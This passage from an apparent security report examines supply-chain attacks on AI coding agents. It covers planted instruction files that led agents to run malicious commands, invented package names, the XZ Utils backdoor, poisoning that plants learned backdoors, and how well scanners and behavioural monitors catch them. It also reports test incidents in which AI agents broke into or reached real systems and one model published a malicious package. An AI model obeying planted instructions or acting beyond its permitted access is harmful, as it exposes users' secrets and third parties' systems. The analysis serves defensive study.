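A December incident at the software company HashiCorp followed a similar pattern. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) reports that the code came from two of the company's automated accounts and that nobody merged any of it into HashiCorp's products. The code only had to run on the build system to steal secrets. Reviewing every change before merging it can therefore be too late if the build system has already run the change with access to secrets.

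### A tampered extension in one marketplace

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a coding agent and editor. Such an extension has the same access to the machine as the editor.

The affected channel was Cursor's marketplace. The same extension can reach developers through several marketplaces, each with its own accounts and copies. To tell whether a colleague who uses Claude Code was at risk, an investigator therefore needs to know where that colleague's copy of the extension came from and when the editor last updated it. In the Cline and LiteLLM cases, too, one channel delivered malware while others delivered clean copies of the same product.

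### Instruction files planted for coding agents

An attacker who can change a project can also change its instruction files to give orders to the next agent that works on it. Developers often copy these files from other projects, as they do skills, and may not read them closely because they contain ordinary text rather than code.

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested planted instructions against two widely used tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers put 314 attacks, covering 70 known hacking techniques, into files of coding rules. In the most vulnerable set-up, the agents carried out the malicious commands 84% of the time.

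That is the highest rate, not the average, and the models are now old. The tests also began with the planted file already in the project, so they don't measure how hard it is to get it there. Newer models would probably differ widely, as they did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions. But instruction files may be harder to resist than tool descriptions, because their normal purpose is to give the agent orders.

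Worms could plant such files automatically wherever they can change a project's code. The FBI reports that Miasma poisons configuration files as it spreads, without specifying which kinds. Replacing an infected package would not remove a file the malware had left in the project, and everyone who later copied the project would also copy the file.

### Packages whose names nobody owns

Language models often recommend packages that do not exist, which attackers can exploit without a stolen token or a convincing imitation. Anyone can register an unused name on most public registries, usually for free, and an agent that later tries to install the package will get whatever the new owner uploaded.

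Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Of the models' 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. The commercial models invented names at an average rate of at least 5.2%, and the open models at 21.7%.

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model will produce it again for somebody else. The team took 500 requests that had produced invented names and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name every time, and in 39% it never gave that name again. An attacker can therefore find names that recur by asking the models ordinary questions. A package registered under one of those names can reach anyone whose model makes the same mistake.

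These results come from models that are now several generations old, and newer ones probably invent fewer package names. Agents can also check whether a package exists before installing it, but an invented name will pass this check once an attacker has registered it.

People can also spread package names that models invent. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, uploaded an empty package under an invented name that models often suggested. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Lanyado found it in the installation instructions for a project from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Many of the downloads were probably automated, so they don't show how many people a malicious version would have harmed.

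When a model makes a mistake while writing a skill, people can spread the mistake by copying the skill. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found that a set of AI-written skills contained instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that had never existed. A model had invented the name without any attacker's involvement, and people had copied the skills into 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before anyone else did, and agents were still trying to download the package. If an attacker had registered it first, every agent that followed a copy of the skill would have run the attacker's code.

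## What the public record shows about attacker effort

Anyone could have registered the package name react-codeshift in a few minutes. Whoever put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include, spent more than two years earning the right to publish the library's releases. Both methods exploit people's willingness to install components on trust, so defenders need some idea of how much effort attackers put in and what they gain.

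### What reuse saves and what it costs

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a shared component can use the same trigger against every copy. This avoids the separate work on each victim that makes targeted intrusions laborious. But the attacker also faces problems that someone with one company's stolen password doesn't.

One of them is delay. A stolen password works or fails within seconds, but poisoned training data has no effect until a developer releases a model trained on it, perhaps many months later. Even then, the attacker may not know whether the poison got past the filters, whether the model learned from it, or whether later training removed the effect. These doubts apply to every copy at once. A simple formula for the average number of victims is

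$$\text{average victims} = p \times N \times r,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the released model has a working backdoor, $N$ is the number of agents that use the model, and $r$ is the share of those agents that meet the trigger while they have the authority to do damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 10%, $N$ is 100,000 and $r$ is 2%. A shared backdoor then averages 200 victims, with a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 2,000. An intruder who makes 2,000 separate attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, also averages 200 victims, but will nearly always end up with between 160 and 240. Targeted intrusions therefore give defenders a steady supply of incidents to learn from, while a year without a shared backdoor incident is weak evidence of safety, because these attacks may produce no victims for years and then thousands at once.

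The trigger also has to reach each agent. Matsuoka treats this as a separate problem from planting the backdoor, and notes that different people may do the two jobs. If the trigger is a rare phrase, someone has to deliver it, for example in an email that many agents will read automatically. Users will bring up a common topic themselves, but the attacker then can't control when or where the backdoor activates, and frequent activations are easier to notice.

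Discovery is the other big cost of reuse. If each activation has a chance $d$ of exposing the backdoor, the chance that $k$ activations all go unnoticed is

$$(1-d)^k.$$

If each activation has a 1% chance of exposing the backdoor ($d$ = 1%), the backdoor has a 37% chance of staying secret through 100 activations and less than a 1% chance through 500. Once somebody understands one copy, everyone can look for the others. The attacker therefore has to choose between using the trigger on many victims quickly and using it on a few for a long time. Separate intrusions carry less of this risk, unless the attacker uses the same tools or servers for all of them.

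Targeted intrusions may also need less human work than they used to. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took about 17,600 actions over five days, and Matsuoka reports that no person directed the individual steps. The intrusion was real, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do with a public model.

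### XZ Utils: two years to earn trust

On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the XZ Utils mailing list, and later sent more. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project as an unpaid hobby and was short of time. From April 2022, people using other names complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) suggests that these people were probably invented to help Jia Tan.

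By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published an official release for the first time. The malicious release came out on 24 February 2024. Its backdoor affected some Linux systems where the program for remote logins also loaded XZ code. It checked incoming connections for hidden commands and let the attacker run them without logging in. The same backdoor worked on all these machines, but the attacker still had to connect to each one.

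Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor on 28 March after noticing that logins used too much processing power. By then, the malicious versions had reached pre-release editions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions. Freund said the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", according to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*.

The attacker's first contribution came 848 days before the malicious release, and the backdoor lasted 33 days after it. The attacker spent about 26 days preparing for each day the backdoor was available. Long preparation gives an attacker access, but it also leaves time for unrelated software changes to break the attack. Five days after the release, a developer proposed a routine clean-up of another program that would apparently have cut the connection the backdoor relied on. The project accepted the change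 on 5 March, before anyone suspected an attack.

The two years of waiting may have taken much less than two years of full-time work. Securelist, a research site run by the security company Kaspersky, found that the Jia Tan account had written more than 500 patches for several projects since early 2022. If each took two hours, the total would be about 1,000 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work. Some of that effort may have gone toward earning trust in other projects at the same time. The public record includes neither a budget nor a confirmed identity for the attacker.

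### North Korean attacks on npm packages

A group linked to North Korea gained access faster by exploiting the trust placed in an existing maintainer instead of building its own. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributed four npm compromises to the group with medium confidence: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios in March 2026. Axios has more than 100 million weekly downloads.

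For debug, chalk and axios, the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer to gain access and then published a malicious update. AWS corrected its post on 11 August to clarify that this method did not apply to typo-crypto. AWS judges that the group wanted money, and that a few popular packages let it reach thousands of organisations far more efficiently than separate attacks would have. The security company Wiz estimated that the malicious code in debug and chalk reached about 1 in 10 cloud environments within two hours. The AWS post doesn't give the group's earnings or costs.

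The typo-crypto attack reached few people, and AWS thinks it was a rehearsal. AWS's investigators did not find it until at least a year later, when they followed up clues from the axios attack. Its malware ran only when the package received a particular kind of input, so ordinary code can have a hidden trigger just as a trained model can. The group reused techniques and code, and the similarities helped AWS link it to the debug and chalk compromises, which were already public.

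AWS describes other attackers who earn trust by publishing something useful and maintaining it for weeks or months before making it malicious. It warns that generative AI can now produce convincing documentation, plausible project histories and invented maintainers. If so, a campaign like Jia Tan's would take far less labour, and one person could run many. But AWS gives no measurement of the labour saved, and a program can't shorten the time a maintainer needs to start trusting a newcomer.

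### Four kinds of attacker

Mass publishing takes far less effort than Jia Tan's attack did. AWS identified more than 150,000 malicious packages from one "token farming" campaign, which published software to collect cryptocurrency rewards. The count shows how easily one campaign can fill a registry, but not how many users it harmed.

Attackers who steal publishing credentials use far fewer packages and much less time. According to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), all the malicious MemTensor releases came out within about three and a half hours on 23 September, and there was no sign that the malware had spread to other packages.

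The table compares these two groups with state-linked attackers and with people who can alter a model's training data or weights. XZ Utils is in the third row because the attack took patience, although nobody has shown that a state was responsible. The table uses Matsuoka's evidence levels, in which A is a controlled experiment and C is a confirmed incident.

| Attacker | Public cases | Reported time or money | Reach | Time to discovery | Evidence |
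|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass publishers | ClawHavoc skills; copied Paperclip skills | ClawHavoc's malware rents for $500 to $1,000 a month; other costs unknown | 335 ClawHavoc skills; 1.7 million recorded installs for Paperclip copies; victims unknown | Paperclip copies: three weeks after they turned malicious; ClawHavoc: unknown | C |
| Thieves of publishing credentials | Trivy and LiteLLM; Cline; MemTensor | Trivy: about three weeks from the first theft to the malicious release; money unknown | Trivy and LiteLLM: more than 2,000 organisations possibly exposed; most victims unknown | Online for 40 minutes (LiteLLM) to about 12 hours (a Trivy add-on); MemTensor unknown | C |
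| State-linked groups, and one patient attacker of unknown backing | typo-crypto, debug, chalk and axios; XZ Utils | XZ Utils: 28 months before the malicious release; money unknown | debug and chalk: about 1 in 10 cloud environments; XZ Utils: pre-release Linux systems; victims unknown | XZ Utils: 33 days; typo-crypto: at least a year; Amazon gives no figure for the others | C |
| People able to alter training data or weights | No confirmed learned backdoor in a released model | Unknown for a real attack | Potentially every agent that uses the model; actual reach unknown | Unknown | A |

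The public record contains little information about what attackers spent. Researchers can count packages and downloads from outside, but they rarely see an attacker's financial records, so claims that a particular attack was cheap usually depend on guesses about how much labour it took.

Malicious code tends to be discovered sooner when more people receive it, as the formula for activations predicts, but only if some of them inspect what they install. The malicious code in LiteLLM, which has millions of downloads a day, lasted 40 minutes, while typo-crypto, which hardly anyone downloaded, lasted at least a year. The Paperclip copies were an exception, since they were popular and still survived for three weeks.

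The attack in the fourth row could eventually spread the furthest, because in experiments that Truong-Le and colleagues cite, backdoors in pretrained models carried over when developers adapted the models to new tasks.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, has a rough scale for the resources behind an attack. It developed the scale for the theft of model weights (RAND, 2024), and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the theft of the know-how used to build AI systems. Each level describes the people, time and money available for a single operation. The last column below is an estimate based on the effort described in public accounts, not a RAND rating.

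| Level | People and time | Budget | Cases that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Registering a package name that models invent |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A skill campaign that uses rented malware |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with access | Up to $1 million | TeamPCP's campaign; XZ Utils, judged by labour |
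| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | No case above clearly needed this much |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, with state infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | None |

The XZ Utils attack is hard to assign to a level because it took longer than a level 4 operation but may have needed very few people. One person working full-time for 28 months does slightly less work than ten people working for three months, which is within level 3. A small group with a steady income could have afforded this attack, although defenders often treat patience as a sign that a government is responsible.

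An attacker's level also describes what the attacker could do, which may be much more than a given attack needs. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That would pay for at least 40 operations at the top of the level 4 budget. Yet the attack on axios worked by deceiving one maintainer, which someone at level 2 might manage with some luck.

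Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to judge which attacks attackers at each level could carry out. They considered software supply-chain attacks feasible even at level 1, because these succeed mainly through the victims' mistakes. An accident reported by Anthropic in July 2026 supports this. During a security evaluation, a model found a reference to a package that did not exist, wrote a malicious one under that name and published it on PyPI. The model did nothing to advertise the package, but according to Matsuoka, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, so some of the others may have been automated too.

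The experts also worried about poisoned data that would make a model leak secrets when triggered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "very sophisticated" attack, and their example is the *Sleeper Agents* experiment rather than a real incident.

### Is poisoning cheap enough to expect from anyone?

Some researchers think defenders should assume that any attacker can poison the material an AI system learns from or reads, and considerable evidence supports this view. Experimenters have planted a simple backdoor with as few as 250 documents, and control of part of a large image dataset once cost $60 a year. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which studies AI agents that do security work, concludes from earlier research that attackers with little money can place content in widely used technical sources.

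A poisoner also doesn't need to succeed the first time, because text left on the web costs almost nothing to maintain and each new model that trains on it is another chance of success. The attacker doesn't have to know which developer will collect the text. Each developer, however, has to keep out every attacker's documents. Since nobody can reliably inspect a finished model for backdoors, it seems reckless to assume that all these attempts have failed.

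But a successful attack may cost far more than a single attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $5,000 for writing, websites and domain names, and 1 attempt in 100 produces a useful backdoor in a major model. Each success then costs $500,000 on average, which only attackers at level 3 or above could plan to spend. An attacker at level 2 could still try once and get lucky. Nobody knows the real success rate, because no public experiment has placed a poisoned document on the open web and produced a working backdoor in a commercial assistant. The backdoors that would be most useful against agents also seem to need more poisoned examples than the gibberish backdoor did.

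The evidence that attacks take little effort is much stronger for material that agents read while they work. Pulipaka and colleagues showed that a poisoned web page or shared document can plant a false memory when an assistant reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a new model. The attacker can first test the page on a public assistant and improve it until it works. Publishing a skill is just as easy. It is sensible to expect these attacks from anyone, including people with a few days and very little money.

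### Would an attacker bother to train a backdoor?

Other specialists say that criminals already have methods that work. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. They write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromises to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. In their view, there is a large academic literature on AI attacks but few documented incidents. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) expresses similar doubt that real attackers use the methods many researchers study, which rely on calculating how a model responds to small changes.

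The incidents fit this view well. Attackers can tell almost at once whether malware has worked, and it does the same thing each time. The people who hijacked MemTensor's packages controlled software that handled agents' memories and could have tried to alter what those agents believed, but they installed a program that steals passwords. The North Korean group had the backing for something more exotic but chose to deceive maintainers. Jia Tan, the most patient of these attackers, also used ordinary malicious code.

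On this argument, a learned backdoor is worth the effort, even for a patient attacker, only if it provides something that a stolen password wouldn't. For example, a government might want one to make a rival's coding agents write weak software.

There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence, though. Pustozerova and colleagues and the 2025 survey both cite the same 2023 research, so they are not independent confirmations, and that research predates the wide use of agents. Attackers have also adopted new methods quickly when these were easy. Most of the harmful features in the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues examined were written instructions, which would have been useless against a conventional program. Attackers seem to prefer whatever is easy and dependable, whether or not it involves the model. If registries become much better at catching malware, learned backdoors will become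 more attractive by comparison.

The bigger difficulty is that a successful hidden attack never enters the record. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The study did not cover data poisoning, but there is no reason to expect poisoning to be easier to detect.

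Old evidence may also disappear. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices a compromise that built up slowly. If logs of the typo-crypto attack had been kept for only six months, an investigator who learned of it a year later would have found them deleted.

How much the absence of a confirmed learned backdoor proves depends on how likely such backdoors are to be discovered. If $m$ released models contain one and each has an independent chance $d$ of public discovery, the chance that none would have been discovered is $(1-d)^m$.

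| Chance of discovering each backdoor | 10 backdoored models | 100 backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |

If investigators find 1 in 20 backdoored models, an empty public record is good evidence that there aren't 100 of them, but hardly any evidence that there aren't 10. If investigators find only 1 in 200, an empty record doesn't rule out even 100. These rates are invented, and real discoveries would not be independent, since a method that exposed one backdoor might soon expose many. Existing tools catch a large share of malicious packages, so the public record gives a better idea of how common those are.

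The public cases support the claim that attackers who get caught usually choose ordinary malware. They don't show that widely used models are free of learned backdoors. The record is least informative about patient, well-resourced attackers, who are the most likely to build such backdoors.

### What different defenders should assume

Someone running an agent at home should assume that a stranger can put a malicious skill, package or web page in its way for almost nothing, without targeting them specifically. Attackers at levels 1 and 2 can cause serious harm. A high install count is little protection, as people who installed the Paperclip copies discovered. A well-known model could contain a learned backdoor, and a home user has no practical way to test for one, but malware or a malicious instruction is a much more likely threat.

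A company should routinely expect level 3 attackers. A supplier it trusts will probably release something malicious eventually, and the company may install it before anyone warns of it, as happened at the European Commission. Companies that hold cryptocurrency, or that a foreign government wants to target, should also expect opponents who spend years preparing an attack. A company that fine-tunes models on records from outside suppliers also takes on some of a model developer's risks, because a supplier can poison those records without getting past the filters on web data.

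Model developers have the most reason to plan for learned backdoors. They should assume that outsiders will try to plant text in their training data, since an attempt costs so little, and that most attempts will fail. But some may succeed, and a model that passes its tests may still have a backdoor. RAND puts insiders at level 3 along with criminal syndicates, and an insider with access to the training data could skip the hardest part of the attack. A popular model may also run in so many agents that an opponent at level 4 or 5 could justify working on an attack for several years and spending millions of dollars, even with a small chance of success.

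## 2025 and 2026: defences and what tests of them found

To guard against a malicious release from a supplier, a company can check components before installing them, control which versions it accepts, and limit what a component can do once it runs. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the checks missed many attacks or raised many false alarms. Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on recognising the attack, but much of the support for them comes from reasoning rather than measurement.

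### Proof of who published a component

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes two schemes for ordinary software packages that could also work for skills. Sigstore lets publishers sign their work without managing a long-lived key. SLSA uses four levels to grade the evidence of how a package was built. In February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace required neither a signature nor a statement of what a skill needs to access.

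Signatures and build records make it harder for a stranger to alter a file on its way to the user, or to publish one under somebody else's identity. They don't help if the publisher is malicious, or if an attacker has taken over the publisher's release system, as with the hijacked npm release that had valid provenance.

An identity check can also rely on the wrong identifier. npm's Trusted Publishing lets a maintainer name a GitHub repository whose automated builds may release a package, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the security company Bloom found that npm recognised the repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. Names can change hands, so anyone who acquired a trusted repository's name could have published the package without stealing anything. GitHub, which owns npm,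 fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. That is an average of about 6,700 each, so most were probably obscure. The figures don't show whether anyone attacked these packages.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

Some scanners look for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Others use a language model to read a skill's instructions and code and judge their purpose.

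Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated 3,214 with a language model. They kept a generated skill only if an agent running it in an isolated environment carried out the intended attack. The table shows six of the 12 set-ups.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
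|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 80.5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 71.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 84.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 99.5% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 (21.5%) | 28.5% |

The scanners that used language models caught the most attacks, but they also flagged many legitimate skills that install programs or request access keys. A malicious skill may do the same things. The difference is whether the skill's stated task justifies these actions, and a fixed pattern can't capture that.

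Most of the scanners did worse when the attack consisted only of written instructions. One caught 99% of the attacks that used code but 75% of those that used text alone. In the detailed results, the strongest scanner caught 97.6% of the text-only attacks, although according to the paper's summary even that scanner "collapses" on them.

Guo and colleagues also tested 11 scanners designed for ordinary packages or for prompt injection. These scanners performed poorly on skills, and the worst flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones.

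VirusTotal ranked near the bottom of the scanners on the full benchmark but would have ranked at the top on the 703 real malicious skills alone, where its detection rate was 66 percentage points higher. Two accounts had published 81% of those real skills, and most of the skills delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus services can recognise. ClawHub's use of VirusTotal is therefore a good defence against the ClawHavoc campaign but a weaker one against other kinds of attack. The full benchmark is also biased, because a model generated four-fifths of its malicious skills and nobody knows how often real attackers will use the methods in them.

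### Why most alarms are false

Half of the skills in the benchmark were malicious, compared with 0.1% to 1% in the larger marketplace studies. Herley's formula for finding rare victims also applies to scanners, so when malicious skills are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If 1% of skills were malicious, only about 4% of the Sentry scanner's alarms would be correct. About 69% of VirusTotal's alarms would be correct, but it would miss nearly four-fifths of the malicious skills.

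Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by analysing a skill's instructions and code as a single program. Their scanner uses a language model to translate each written step into a simple statement, such as "read this file" or "send this to that address", and links the statements to the skill's scripts. It then uses fixed rules to trace data between the instructions and the code. This suits attacks split between them, like the altered PowerPoint skill.

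In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the new scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, averaged over five language models. It wrongly flagged between 14 and 34 of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Its average accuracy was 85.6%, against 83.1% for AI-Infra-Guard, but the whole difference came from one language model. With the other four, AI-Infra-Guard averaged 86.4% and the new scanner 85.9%. The new scanner's clearest advantage is that its results depend less on the choice of model.

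When the team ran the scanner on 66,157 ClawHub skills, it flagged 2,473, and reviewers confirmed 627 of those as malicious. It flagged under 3% of the skills not confirmed as malicious, compared with about 24% of the harmless ones in the laboratory test, so ordinary skills seem to be easier to clear than test skills. About 1 in 4 alarms was right, compared with the estimate of 1 in 25, but two bulk uploaders had published 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Without those, 75 of 1,921 alarms were right, or about 1 in 26. The team reviewed only the flagged skills, so the number of malicious skills the scanner missed is unknown.

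A scanner's results on its maker's own test can be misleading. SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's scanner, raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless skills in its own benchmark, but it flagged about 80 of the 117 harmless skills that Zhao and colleagues chose.

Bhardwaj also proves that, in a simplified model of how skills run, a skill that SkillFortify reports as safe can't access more than it declares. The proof doesn't establish that the declared access is reasonable, so a skill that declares access to every file could pass.

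### Content that changes after the scan

Even a perfect scanner can check only the content it receives. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless skill that sent agents to a web page under AIR's control. The skill passed every scanner the company tried. AIR then changed the page, so agents received instructions that nobody had reviewed (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

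AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed this number and that AIR was launching its own marketplace, but judges the method sound. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) used public GitHub records to trace the skill's submission and review, and found that the file was still available in September.

Many legitimate skills use outside pages in the same way, for instance to get current documentation. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. A company can reduce the risk by copying the outside material into the version it reviews, but it then has to keep the copy up to date. If it doesn't make a copy, it has to check the page again whenever the page changes, and the page's owner could show the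 checker something different from what the agent receives.

### Pinning, and the Plugin4Shell flaw

Pinning protects users from changes to the component itself. The strongest form records a hash of the files rather than a version label, because attackers can point a version label at different code, as they did with Trivy's add-ons.

Pinning a skill to one version doesn't pin its dependencies. Developers of ordinary packages use a lock file to pin those too. SkillFortify can produce a lock file for skills, and in tests with 1,000 linked components it took a median of 27 milliseconds to find compatible versions. That is fast enough for practical use, but few skills list their dependencies in a form a program can use.

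A pin also gives no protection unless the agent checks that it received the pinned version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, disclosed that four major coding agents skipped this check for plugins, the add-ons that users install from marketplaces. Somebody who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code and still report the approved version. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so the attack required no action from the user.

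The repair is to compare the installed files with the pin and stop if they don't match. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the position on 21 September:

| Agent | Maker | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | None yet |
| Gemini CLI | Google | None planned, because Google is retiring it |

A marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the check has to happen inside the agent, so users have to update the agent itself. AIR's phrase "millions of agents affected" refers to agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. On Matsuoka's scale this is Level B evidence, a weakness in real products without a confirmed attack.

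An attacker would still need control of the plugin's repository, but AIR separately reports hijacks of 925 skills through the repositories behind them. Even a pin that works preserves whatever the reviewer approved, so anything malicious the reviewer missed will be in every later installation. Users also go without security fixes until somebody approves a newer version.

### Waiting before installing a new release

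Many hijacked releases disappear within hours, so a company can avoid them by waiting before it uses a new release. The table applies waiting periods of 1, 7 and 30 days to earlier cases. It assumes the wait starts when the files last changed.

| Case | Time until discovery or removal | Shortest wait that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | 1 day |
| Cline | About 8 hours | 1 day |
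| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | 1 day |
| Trivy add-on | About 12 hours | 1 day |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 3 weeks | 30 days |
| XZ Utils | 33 days | None of the three |
| typo-crypto | At least a year | None of the three |

A one-day wait before installing would have been enough for the four hijacked products, but a 30-day wait would have ended three days before anyone discovered the XZ backdoor. The protection also depends on when the wait starts. The Trivy attackers attached malicious code to version labels that were years old, so a rule based on the label's age would have allowed it. Someone who waited seven days after the Paperclip copies were first listed would have installed them the day after they became malicious.

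Waiting to install new releases delays security fixes as well as attacks. Companies therefore need a way to let urgent fixes through, but an attacker may present a malicious release as an urgent fix. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed the machines of people who had just installed it. If everybody waited, discovery would depend on researchers and automated scanners that examine new releases immediately.

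People can't apply such a rule by hand to everything an agent installs. Bloom reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and up to 350 on a developer's, or nearly 12 a day. Trent recommends sending package installations through a proxy, a server that passes on only what the company allows. The proxy could also enforce the wait automatically.

### Searching a model for a hidden trigger

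Hashes and waiting periods can show that a model is the one its maker released, but not what it learned in training. A defender can look for a trigger by testing inputs until one produces strange behaviour, but this is impractical without a way to narrow the search. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years.

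Researchers use the model's internal calculations to guide the search for backdoors. Neural Cleanse works backwards from a change in the output to an input that would cause it. Other methods look for training examples that produce an unusual pattern of activity inside the model. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) notes that such methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

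According to Matsuoka, experimenters have reconstructed some triggers that other researchers planted. Finding a trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor. But triggers that aren't fixed phrases are much harder to search for, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

Inspecting the weights or the activity they produce has also given mixed results. Boisvert and colleagues' method, for example, flagged nearly all of the harmless work.

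### Monitoring what an agent does

A monitor can look for signs of a backdoor in an agent's actions, without access to the model's internals. Sanna recorded 1,198 runs by agents using six models. Half the runs were normal and half had simulated backdoors. The simulated backdoors came from bad examples in the agent's instructions or from altered tools, so the study doesn't cover backdoors in the model's weights. A small program learned to distinguish the two groups using 51 measurements, such as how long each step took, which tools the agent used and how much data it handled.

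| How Sanna trained the monitor | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| On one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| On all six models together | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| On all six, with the model's name supplied | 90.6% | 90.6% |

A monitor trained on one model did no better than chance on the others. Each model behaves differently, and timing varied especially widely. Sanna acknowledges that some of that variation may come from the companies' servers.

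Most of the improvement came from training the monitor on all six models. Giving the monitor the name of the model it is watching, as Sanna recommends, added 0.8 percentage points, or about two of the 240 runs in the test. A company that changes models will need new training examples whether or not it supplies the name.

These figures are probably optimistic. Sanna included a backdoored run only if at least two of its measurements differed noticeably from normal, which left out the stealthiest runs. The simulated attackers also did not try to avoid the monitor.

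Sanna works out what the error rates would mean for a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 1% are backdoored. The monitor would miss 7 of the 100 backdoored sessions and wrongly flag about 703 clean ones. A person would still have to review nearly 800 flagged sessions a day, of which only about 1 in 9 would be backdoored.

### Limits that don't depend on recognising the attack

Restricting what an agent can do works even if nobody knows that a component is malicious. An agent that only summarises documents can have read-only access. One that runs code can work in an isolated environment without a network connection. Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or publishing a package, can require approval.

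Matsuoka stresses that something outside the model has to enforce these limits. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found six in which models had reached the systems of real organisations. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a written statement could not block access that a misunderstanding with a partner had left available. By contrast, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, technical restrictions blocked its attempt to use the build system to get more credentials.

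Isolating agents in a sandbox also stopped an attack in a laboratory experiment called AgentWorm. In the attack, a single message could infect an agent and spread to others by changing the agent's stored settings. As a related precaution, OpenClaw's documentation suggests using a separate agent with few permissions to read untrusted material.

Choosing a resistant model also helps, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Matsuoka cites tests by CAISI, a centre at NIST, in which planted instructions led one version of DeepSeek R1 to try to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 set-ups. Those models are now old, and 4% is still too high for an agent that handles thousands of documents.

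If developers had to approve each of the 12 packages their agents install in a day, many would soon stop reading the requests. It is better to ask people to approve only rare, serious actions and have a program refuse requests such as deleting files in bulk.

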